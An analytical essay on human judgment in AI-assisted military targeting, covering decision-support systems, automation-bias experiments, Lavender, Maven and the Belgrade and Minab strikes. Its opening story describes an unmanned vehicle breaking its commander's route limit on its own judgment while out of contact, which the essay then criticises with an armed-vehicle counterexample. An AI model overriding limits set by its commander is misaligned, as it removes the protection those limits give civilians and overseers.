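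In a story used to illustrate the idea, an unmanned vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The commander picks one partly under trees and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

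The proposal is meant to cover all military uses of AI, but the story is about a rescue, in which the vehicle behaves sensibly and as most people would want. Suppose instead that the commander had told an armed vehicle to stay five kilometres from a village and, while out of contact, it went closer because it calculated that this would serve the purpose of the attack. Approval afterwards would not help anyone it had killed. The limits in Miller's tank example protect civilians only because the weapon can't override them.

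Mission command also depends on mutual trust, which the paper accepts does not apply to machines. The commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but the vehicle does not trust the commander. It suggests that one-way confidence may be enough for a task like the one in its story. That may be so for judging whether the machine can do its job, but trust between soldiers also lets a subordinate tell a commander that an order is a mistake. The vehicle can do some of this, since it presents options, repeats its orders back and reports problems, but it has no responsibility of its own for carrying out a bad order.

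"Command" is still a better word than "control" for what senior officers do, and the paper is right that people can shape an operation without steering every machine. But "command" may lead people to assume that machines have the qualities of soldiers. The paper recognises this danger in its hypothetical example of a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, while the soldiers come to think it has a favourite. Yet the paper also proposes giving robots the equivalent of a rank.

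### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even assuming that machines eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. They reason that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, so a soldier may decide not to shoot. A machine that applies the law perfectly might attack every lawful target it finds.

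They borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

The usual answer to such stories is that human feelings also lead soldiers to commit atrocities. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore value choice itself rather than compassion. As long as a person decides, they argue, neither the soldier nor the target has to regard the outcome as fixed. They even count mercy shown on a whim. Their argument avoids the objection about cruel soldiers only because they assume that machines obey the law at least as well as soldiers do. If machines obeyed it much better, keeping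 soldiers in charge to preserve this freedom would lead to more civilian deaths. They accept that a dramatic improvement could outweigh their argument, and that the argument would be weaker if engineers built machines that sometimes held back.

Prior judgment preserves part of this freedom. A government can leave power stations off its target list even if the law would allow it to attack some of them, and a commander can forbid attacks on retreating troops. These decisions can spare far more people than one soldier's decision not to shoot, and a machine can carry them out. But they only cover situations that somebody thought of in advance. Orwell had no reason to spare the man holding up his trousers until he saw him, and no rules of engagement contain an exception for such a case.

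For this reason, Shany and Shereshevsky define control narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene while a weapon is engaging a target, which excludes decisions made beforehand. Yet modern forces gave up much of Orwell's kind of freedom long before AI. The F-16 pilot in the cloud can refuse to release the bomb but will never see anyone in the compound, and artillery crews are usually in the same position. If the objection is to losing sight of the target, it also applies to much of ordinary warfare. The objection is weaker when the target is an unoccupied radar than when it is a person.

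Shany and Shereshevsky treat decision-support systems more leniently. In their view, an officer who always follows the software's recommendations still exercises human agency if he is formally able to refuse, even under heavy pressure to agree. They leave aside whether the recommendations are accurate and whether people can check them. By that standard, the operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on also exercises agency, which suggests that the formal ability to refuse is worth little by itself. Orwell was free to hold fire and could also see the man. An officer watching live video of a target might likewise see a reason to hold fire, but one shown only coordinates and a confidence score would see no such reason on the screen, even though he is just as free to refuse.

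## When the machine's output comes before the human judgment

In Ekelhof's F-16 example, people chose the target and the aircraft's computer only timed the release. A decision-support system is usually involved much earlier, filtering, ranking and describing possible targets before a person judges what it presents. The evidence for the prior-judgment argument comes from campaigns in which people judge first, so the argument may not hold when the software's output comes first.

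### One building, two orders

Suppose an enemy brigade keeps its shells in a long shed inside a walled yard, in a town behind the front.

If people judge first, an analyst starts by asking where the brigade gets its ammunition. The analyst uses drone video to follow lorries from the front back to a shed in a yard, studies several weeks of images and asks a colleague what the shed was before the war. The analyst reports evidence that the shed is an ammunition store and mentions something odd, a family car that parks in the yard every evening. The validation board sends the analyst back to find out about the car. Software calculates how many bombs to use on the shed only after the board is satisfied.

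If software goes first, it searches video, satellite images and phone records for the whole region and scores every building by how closely it resembles known ammunition stores. It drops the buildings below a threshold and ranks the rest. In the morning an analyst finds the yard ranked fourteenth, with a box around the shed, the label "probable ammunition store", a score of 87 percent and a two-sentence summary. The summary doesn't mention the car, so nobody asks about it before the analyst agrees and an officer approves the attack.

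| Decision | People first | Software first |
|---|---|---|
| Which buildings deserve study | An analyst, starting from a question about supplies | Software, by score |
| What the shed is | An analyst, from images and reports | Software, then an analyst who has read its label |
| Whether the evidence is good enough | A board that can question the analyst | An officer with a score and a summary |
| When to release the bomb | The aircraft's computer | The aircraft's computer |

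Independent human judgment here means a view that someone forms from the evidence before seeing a machine's answer. That judgment decides everything except the moment of release when people go first, but it may decide nothing about this particular shed when software does. People did decide what counts as an ammunition store and where to set the threshold, but those decisions were about buildings in general. The analyst can still open the original images and work out what the shed is, but by then has read the software's answer and needs a reason to depart from it.

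A reviewer can reject a bad entry on the list, but omissions are harder to catch because nobody sees them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what the article calls "decision space construction", some options never appear. Perhaps the brigade has a second store in open country that scored just below the threshold. Article 57 requires an officer to choose the target less dangerous to civilians, but an officer who has never heard of the second store cannot choose it.

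Commanders have always worked from lists that other people filtered, and human analysts miss things too. One difference when an AI system does the filtering is that operators rarely know it the way they know a person. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, points out that an operator who receives an order usually has some idea of the commander's training, preferences and biases, and can use that knowledge to decide whether to object. A board can also ask a human analyst "how do you know?" and hear from the person who formed the view.

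### Speed, scale and sources nobody can check

The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe how these systems change human judgment through speed, scale and "cognitive outsourcing", meaning uncritical reliance on what the software presents. Together these create a "choice architecture", a set of conditions that shapes what people notice and decide. People remain part of the process but increasingly approve outputs without questioning the intelligence behind them.

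Speed matters because software can shorten every step except the human check, which then delays the rest. Woodcock and Dorsey defend this "friction" because it gives people time to verify a source, have doubts or consider the law. In the example of the yard, sending the analyst back to ask about the car might take a day, but in that time somebody could discover that a caretaker's family lives behind the shed.

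Schwarz adds a psychological reason, taken from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. People reason deliberately about weighty or unfamiliar matters and automatically about routine ones. When they reason automatically, they decide quickly, but they dismiss doubts, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore absent evidence. The faster a system works, the less likely its operator is to reason deliberately. A hurried reviewer would overlook absent evidence like the missing car.

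Time is short when the target is a loaded missile launcher, which may fire or drive away, but not when it is a shed full of shells that will still be there tomorrow. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. That seems right whenever the hurry comes from the force's own procedures rather than the enemy.

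A staff that can study ten targets a week but receives 500 from a machine must ignore most of them or spend less time on each. Scale can matter even when every target is lawful and correctly identified. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software removes much of that limit, so a war could become far more destructive without anyone breaking the law.

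This also affects prior judgment. A government that approved "ammunition stores" as a class of target when its staff could find 100 a year accepted a certain amount of destruction. The same approval formally covers far more once software can find 18,000, though the government may never have considered a campaign of that size.

Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. As a remedy, Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have considered a presumption that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. They have also considered allowing such strikes only against high-value targets, though somebody would have to define "high-value", and the defender might respond by moving its forces closer to civilians.

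Reliance becomes dangerous when reviewers cannot inspect what they rely on. Human Rights Watch lists several kinds of opacity, and the officer looking at the yard could face all of them. The software may give no readable account of how it reached 87 percent or what data it used. An error may come from the way a camera, a classifier and a screen work together, so testing each part separately would not reveal it. Military secrecy or a supplier's trade secrets may hide the explanation. Or the system may be explainable, but nobody has written the explanation down, trained the officer to read it or allowed time for it. The officer then applies the law to a description of the situation that they cannot test.

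Schwarz describes a well-known example from computer science, a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It learned to rely on the background, because the wolves in the pictures tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. Such a network can give a dog in the snow a high score for "wolf", and that score looks the same as one based on the animal itself. Anyone who sees the photograph will spot the mistake without knowing how the network works. A score is therefore no substitute for the original images and reports, and access to them will often help a reviewer more than a technical explanation of the software.

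### How the system shapes the people who control it

Schwarz goes further, arguing that the person is part of a larger system of sensors, data and screens rather than someone who stands outside a tool and decides how to use it. That system influences what the person notices and which actions seem natural. Users tend to treat sophisticated software as the expert and themselves as novices. Training and long experience might correct this, but engineers update AI systems often, so an operator's understanding of them can go out of date. Schwarz doubts that people in this position can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires.

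The political scientist Ingvild Bode reaches a related conclusion in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), which draws on open sources about air-defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems that armed forces already use. Air-defence operators once actively controlled their systems but now mostly supervise them. They may have nothing useful to do for long periods and then only a couple of seconds to decide whether to fire. With decision-support systems, people and software share what Bode calls a "decision-making space", in which control does not run only from people to software. The software performs some of the cognitive tasks, and people react to its output.

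Bode is mainly concerned that standards are changing gradually. Each time a force adopts a system that leaves its operators with less control, and other states accept this, the practice helps define how much control counts as enough. According to Bode, nobody intended the present, reduced standard, which built up over decades of decisions about design and use. Bode therefore wants states to choose the standard openly, and to begin by saying what each person in the process is there to achieve. That would help in the case of the yard, where the analyst and the officer might each assume that the other checks the evidence.

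Bode's study is better evidence about air defence, where many systems have long records, than about decision support, where most public reporting covers only a few cases. Schwarz's argument is mainly philosophical and in places too sweeping. For example, Schwarz claims that the imbalance between people and AI systems produces outcomes "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions", but several experiments count against this.

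### What experiments have found

Researchers look for two opposite faults in people who receive a machine's advice: automation bias, which means relying on the advice too much, and algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest early experiment in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, about 20 percent of answers changed after advice from the algorithm. The figure was 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent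 for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice but not whether they relied on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed this in a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, by giving the same task to 236 future officers, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages are based on all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice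 was right. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model gives rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's initial answer. It comes from 516 cadet trials, roughly the number of easier rounds in which the algorithm gave any advice. If matching rounds are included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice.

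Aversion to a machine's output can still be deadly. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Bode lists the incident among disasters in which the difficulty of working with complex air-defence systems played a part. The two explanations are compatible, since a correct output is of little use to a crew too overwhelmed to take it in.

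*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the experimental study closest to AI-assisted targeting. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

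This finding is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers simply obey a targeting system, but much weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. It concerns how willing people were to approve a strike, and someone can be wary of software in general without being able to tell which of its targets is wrong. More detail may also lead people to approve more strikes without making their decisions more accurate, particularly if the detail comes from the same faulty source as the recommendation.

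In an Australian experiment, labels like those that image-recognition software produces had no detectable effect on trainee officers' decisions to shoot, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 trainees 12 video clips each and asked them to act as the gunner of a remote weapon. In some clips, a person aimed a rifle at friendly soldiers, while in others the person held only a phone or camera. Only some of the clips carried labels. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see.

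### What would carry over to a targeting staff

The order of events limits how far the more reassuring results apply to a targeting staff. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which guaranteed an independent judgment. In the Australian experiment, participants could see the rifle or phone as well as the label. An officer reviewing a list gets the machine's answer first and may never see the building. The cadets' low error rate is therefore better evidence about people who judge first than about people who start from a ranked list. The result also suggests an easy precaution, which is to have an analyst write down what the images show before seeing the label and score. The Israeli experiment is more relevant here because its participants responded to a recommendation.

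Experience with the software may also matter. The West Point survey took about 12 minutes, and much of the advice was visibly wrong. A targeting staff might use a system for months and find that it is nearly always right. A 2016 review of research on automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 flagged buildings and found every flag correct may understandably look less carefully at the next one.

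Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if procedures require more trust in software than its accuracy justifies, the results can be bad even if nobody is personally biased. An article in War on the Rocks similarly faults institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation. An analyst with doubts about a building may still approve it as a target if the commander expects a certain number of targets by noon.

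### Lavender

The best-known reports of hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system for flagging suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the system had been wrong about 10 percent of the time in a manual check of several hundred names.

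If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male is a human judgment, but it catches only one kind of error. It cannot reveal that a man has the same name as a militant or is using a phone that once belonged to one.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to a legal article in *JUSTICE*, a basic principle of the Israeli military is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle is compatible with almost any length of review because it does not specify how much the commander has to know.

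Later accounts support parts of both versions. An investigation in the NZ Herald reported that Lavender uses a percentage score to predict how likely a person is to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the denial. It also reported that intelligence reports for senior leaders did not show how staff had obtained the information. If so, a general could not have known whether a target came from an analyst or an algorithm, and so could not have chosen to check the algorithm's targets more carefully. Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

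The length of the reviews remains in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later investigation by the *Washington Post*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. But even on this account, the machine's output came before any human judgment about a particular man, unlike in the F-16 case. A commander who accepts everyone above a set score has judged a class of people, and if one name in ten is wrong, the score is a poor way to establish that a particular man belongs to that class.

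The account of Lavender also seems to conflict with the Israeli experiment, in which soldiers distrusted software. One reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. They may have, but both accounts could also be accurate if soldiers who are wary of software as individuals approve its targets quickly when their commanders expect it.

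### How software could improve the judgment

None of this means that people judge better without AI. Most of the drone video that Ekelhof described never reached an analyst. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that these tools can give states a more comprehensive picture of the battlefield. States could use it to protect civilians as well as to find targets. The software might have detected the family car in video that no analyst had time to watch.

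Software can also save a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that, ideally, leaving technical detail to machines would give people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. *Prediction and Judgment*, by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, argues that as machines make prediction easier, good data and clear human judgment become more valuable.

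Finding outdated target records may be the most promising use of AI. Staff cannot keep rereading hundreds of thousands of records, but software could compare each one with recent images and flag buildings that have changed since the last review. An analyst can assess a building before seeing the software's output, and the software can then look for evidence against that assessment. This keeps the analyst's judgment independent and adds a check that it would not otherwise have had.

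According to a Pentagon report, the department's centre for protecting civilians developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which together cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy, and note that the centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025. The benefit depends on what the force does with the time saved. It could examine each target more thoroughly, or process about thirty times as many with no more attention to each.

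### What company red lines leave out

Public debate about military AI has largely overlooked this practice. In February 2026, a contract dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic drew attention to the "red lines" that AI companies set on military use. Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that these lines are a very low standard, focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons, and divert attention from the decision-support tools that the companies are helping to build. The United States credits such tools with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran.

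Officials can respect this kind of red line without changing how they work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true even if an officer approves a flagged building after a glance at the score.

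The red lines match a common public worry. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country. Respondents did not oppose all military uses of AI. A company that promises to avoid fully autonomous weapons therefore addresses what worries people most, but its promise does not cover a practice that is already widespread.

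Shoker and Dorsey would shift the burden of proof to states, which would have to show before deployment that people can use a system lawfully in the conditions they will face. Companies mostly test their models in controlled settings, which reveal little about how tired staff will use them when ordered to get through thousands of outputs quickly. Shoker and Dorsey want evaluators to test the model together with its data, screen, operators, command structure and pace of work. A company can ban fully autonomous weapons without running such a test, and the ban would still let it supply the software that put the walled yard fourteenth on the list.

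## Two strikes on the wrong building: Belgrade in 1999 and Minab in 2026

Ekelhof's F-16 pilot flew through cloud at night with satellite-guided bombs and had almost no way to tell whether the analysts had picked the right building. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber crew was in the same position. At about midnight they dropped five bombs of the same type on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which their orders identified as a military supply headquarters.

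On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles struck a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. A US intelligence database still listed the building as a military site. People had judged both targets in advance, as the prior-judgment argument says they do, and both judgments were wrong. Nobody used AI to choose the embassy, and it is disputed whether AI played any part in choosing the school.

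### How the CIA located the wrong building

The United States publicly explained the Belgrade bombing within eleven weeks. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, presented the findings in Beijing in June, and the State Department's *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* reproduces his presentation. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, addressed Congress in July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999), as did John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). All three spoke for the government that had dropped the bombs, and Pickering acknowledged that many people in China believed the attack was intentional. Their accounts of what went wrong agree closely.

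The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which helped supply the Yugoslav military. CIA officers began considering it in March. They had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a guided bomb needs coordinates. In mid-April they looked for the address on three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997. None of the maps showed the directorate or the embassy's current location.

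An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position with a method soldiers learn for roughly locating distant objects. The officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east, whose addresses were known. This works only if the house numbers on parallel streets line up, and in this part of Belgrade they did not. The lines led to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

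The no-strike list of protected places should have exposed the mistake, but it had the embassy's old address, some four miles away. Staff had not compiled the list independently of the target database, and every US database that included the embassy still had the address it had left in 1996. The new address was in the phone book, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in a database. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, not "non-targets", so embassies got little attention.

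### Why the reviews missed it

The CIA considered the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The agency had never before assembled and proposed a complete target package by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so. The package went to the US European Command and the Joint Staff without any caution about the location, and reviewers there assumed it was right. European Command compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database. Pickering called this a circular process that could not have revealed the original error.

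The reviewers worked hard on other questions, such as the directorate's military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to its neighbours. Hamre told Congress that the approval stage had failed because of a check it normally omitted: "Normally we do not question the mechanical aspects of target siting". This weakens the case for treating target validation as proof of control, because a board could ask nearly every question in NATO's doctrine, answer each one correctly for the directorate, and still approve an attack on the embassy.

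One intelligence officer doubted that the marked building was the directorate's headquarters, though he never suspected that it was an embassy. He came across the target by chance, outside his normal duties, and remembered that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his suspicion, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list, and by the time he reached someone in Naples the bomber was on its way. People remembered the call differently, and those in Europe thought he meant that the building was a legitimate target even if it was not the headquarters.

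The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. Less than a year later the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others, and Tenet praised the officer who had raised the alarm, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*.

Hamre said that NATO had attacked more than 900 targets and caused unintended damage 30 times. In ten of those cases, weapons hit the intended target but also killed civilians. The embassy was the only known case in which staff had the wrong building for a legitimate target, so Hamre estimated that the system for locating targets had worked 99.9 percent of the time. That estimate was optimistic in July 1999, because three other cases involved people identifying the wrong target and investigators had not yet found the cause of another fourteen.

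### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the compound. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit in quick succession while 170 to 264 students were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Counts of the dead range from at least 157 to 182. Woodcock and Dorsey report at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Just Security reports 165 or more. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which matched some names on lists of the dead with names on body bags and coffins. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower figures are minimums, so they do not contradict the higher ones.

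As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published its findings. By 11 March, unnamed officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and other coverage. A general from outside Central Command, the US headquarters running the war, then led a full investigation. Members of Congress say the general submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But on 20 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that it was still going on and that the results would come out "when the time comes", in the words of *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

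The evidence about Minab is therefore much weaker than that about Belgrade. It comes mostly from unnamed officials, journalists' analysis of satellite images and one former analyst. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that commanders had also not ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

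### An old record and the warnings about it

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the military's main target database, which was built in the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The entry for the school building had not changed since at least 2013, according to Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026), also published in revised form in the *Guardian*. According to another report, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, but that may be the age of the pictures rather than of the database entry.

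The entry was probably correct when somebody wrote it. A *Washington Post* analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The officer who misplaced the directorate in Belgrade was wrong from the start, but in Minab, as with the embassy's old address, a sound judgment seems to have gone out of date while people still relied on it.

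Several people reportedly noticed that the site had changed. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019. The note never reached commanders because the analyst's digital tool had no link to the target database. People reviewed the building several times after it had changed, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.

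The neglect was widespread. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst says that staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years but often did not. The analyst also says the agency had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Analysts repeatedly warned their superiors, who considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

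CNN's sources make the more serious allegation that senior officers received messages, shortly before the war, warning that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). These alerts appeared on the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of the sources told Cohen that commanders went ahead for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

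CNN's report is compatible with the one about the lost note, because commanders may have known that their records were old without knowing that this particular building had become a school. But given the duty to verify targets, a warning about the records' age was reason enough to check. A current satellite image or an internet search might have been enough for that check. US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence. One former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether anyone carried it out.

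Tenet had heard and given similar warnings in 1999. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that two months before the embassy bombing, he signed a secret paper saying that agencies should keep their databases ready for daily military use rather than wait for a crisis to update them. After the bombing, Tenet told Congress that the DIA had set up rapid procedures for critical updates and that keeping databases current now had a higher priority. Agencies would also report whenever a foreign embassy moved. These reforms evidently did not ensure that, 27 years later, someone would correct the entry for a building that had become a school.

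### Maven and the pace of the campaign

The main targeting software in the Iran campaign was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Google dropped its part of that project after more than 4,000 employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir took it over. Maven combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intelligence reports in one program. Staff previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Baker, whose description relies on public demonstrations and training material.

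An operator can turn something on Maven's map into a formal detection with three clicks. The target then moves across a screen of columns, one for each stage. The software ranks combinations of aircraft and weapon, and an officer picks one. Depending on who is using it, Maven then sends the package to another officer for approval or directly for execution. Albergotti (2026) reports in Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Maven can also suggest targets and that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

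The Iran campaign covered roughly 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That is nearly thirty times the rate over Kosovo, where NATO attacked about 900 targets in 78 days, or fewer than 12 a day. The comparison is rough because armed forces differ in how they count targets and the United States had been compiling its list for Iran for decades, but no plausible adjustment would bring the two rates close together.

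US officials say that people make the final decisions. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Cooper said that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike on the school. The officials may well be right, but people also made every decision in the Belgrade strike, and none of them knew what the building was.

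### What is known about AI's part in the strike

Cooper's statement establishes that American forces used AI in choosing targets during the campaign. No public evidence shows that software selected, ranked or described the school.

Reports conflict on what language models did in the campaign as a whole. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets attacked in the first 96 hours. Baker denies that language models find targets at all. Baker says they are a late addition that summarises documents and answers questions, while older image-recognition and sensor software detects targets. Both versions could be partly right if a language model retrieved sites that were already on a list and reporters described this as suggesting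 targets.

Accounts of the school strike are no clearer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says a preliminary military assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated list that people had not supervised adequately, but it also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common human error and not new technology. They had an obvious interest in defending the technology, but an old database entry is enough to explain why somebody mistook the school for a military building. *Kill Chain* states that Maven "processed that list". That is likely, given how widely staff used Maven, but nobody has published the record of this target's approval.

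### Analysts, institutions or speed

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who build target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Analysts overlooked small changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Software is well suited to checking old records against new images and public sources.

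This is persuasive about what software could do, but software's record at recognising objects is less impressive. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. Those figures may be a poor guide to current systems or to the different task of spotting a new wall around a building.

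The problem has more to do with when staff use the software. According to Albergotti's sources, people normally review targets a day or two before a strike and send one for computer comparison if they notice something odd. But a reviewer with old information has little reason to notice anything odd, so staff don't send the cases where the software would help most. Albergotti wrote in March, before CNN reported the warnings. If CNN's report is correct, an automatic alert did prompt people to check, and they decided not to.

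Baker thinks the argument about Claude distracts from what the military did to its own procedures. Maven reduced the number of people, systems and hours involved in targeting, which left fewer chances for someone to raise a doubt. In 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or 72 seconds per decision for each of the twenty soldiers who tested the system. Baker argues that organisations depend on people who notice when a case does not fit the rules, but treat the time this takes as waste.

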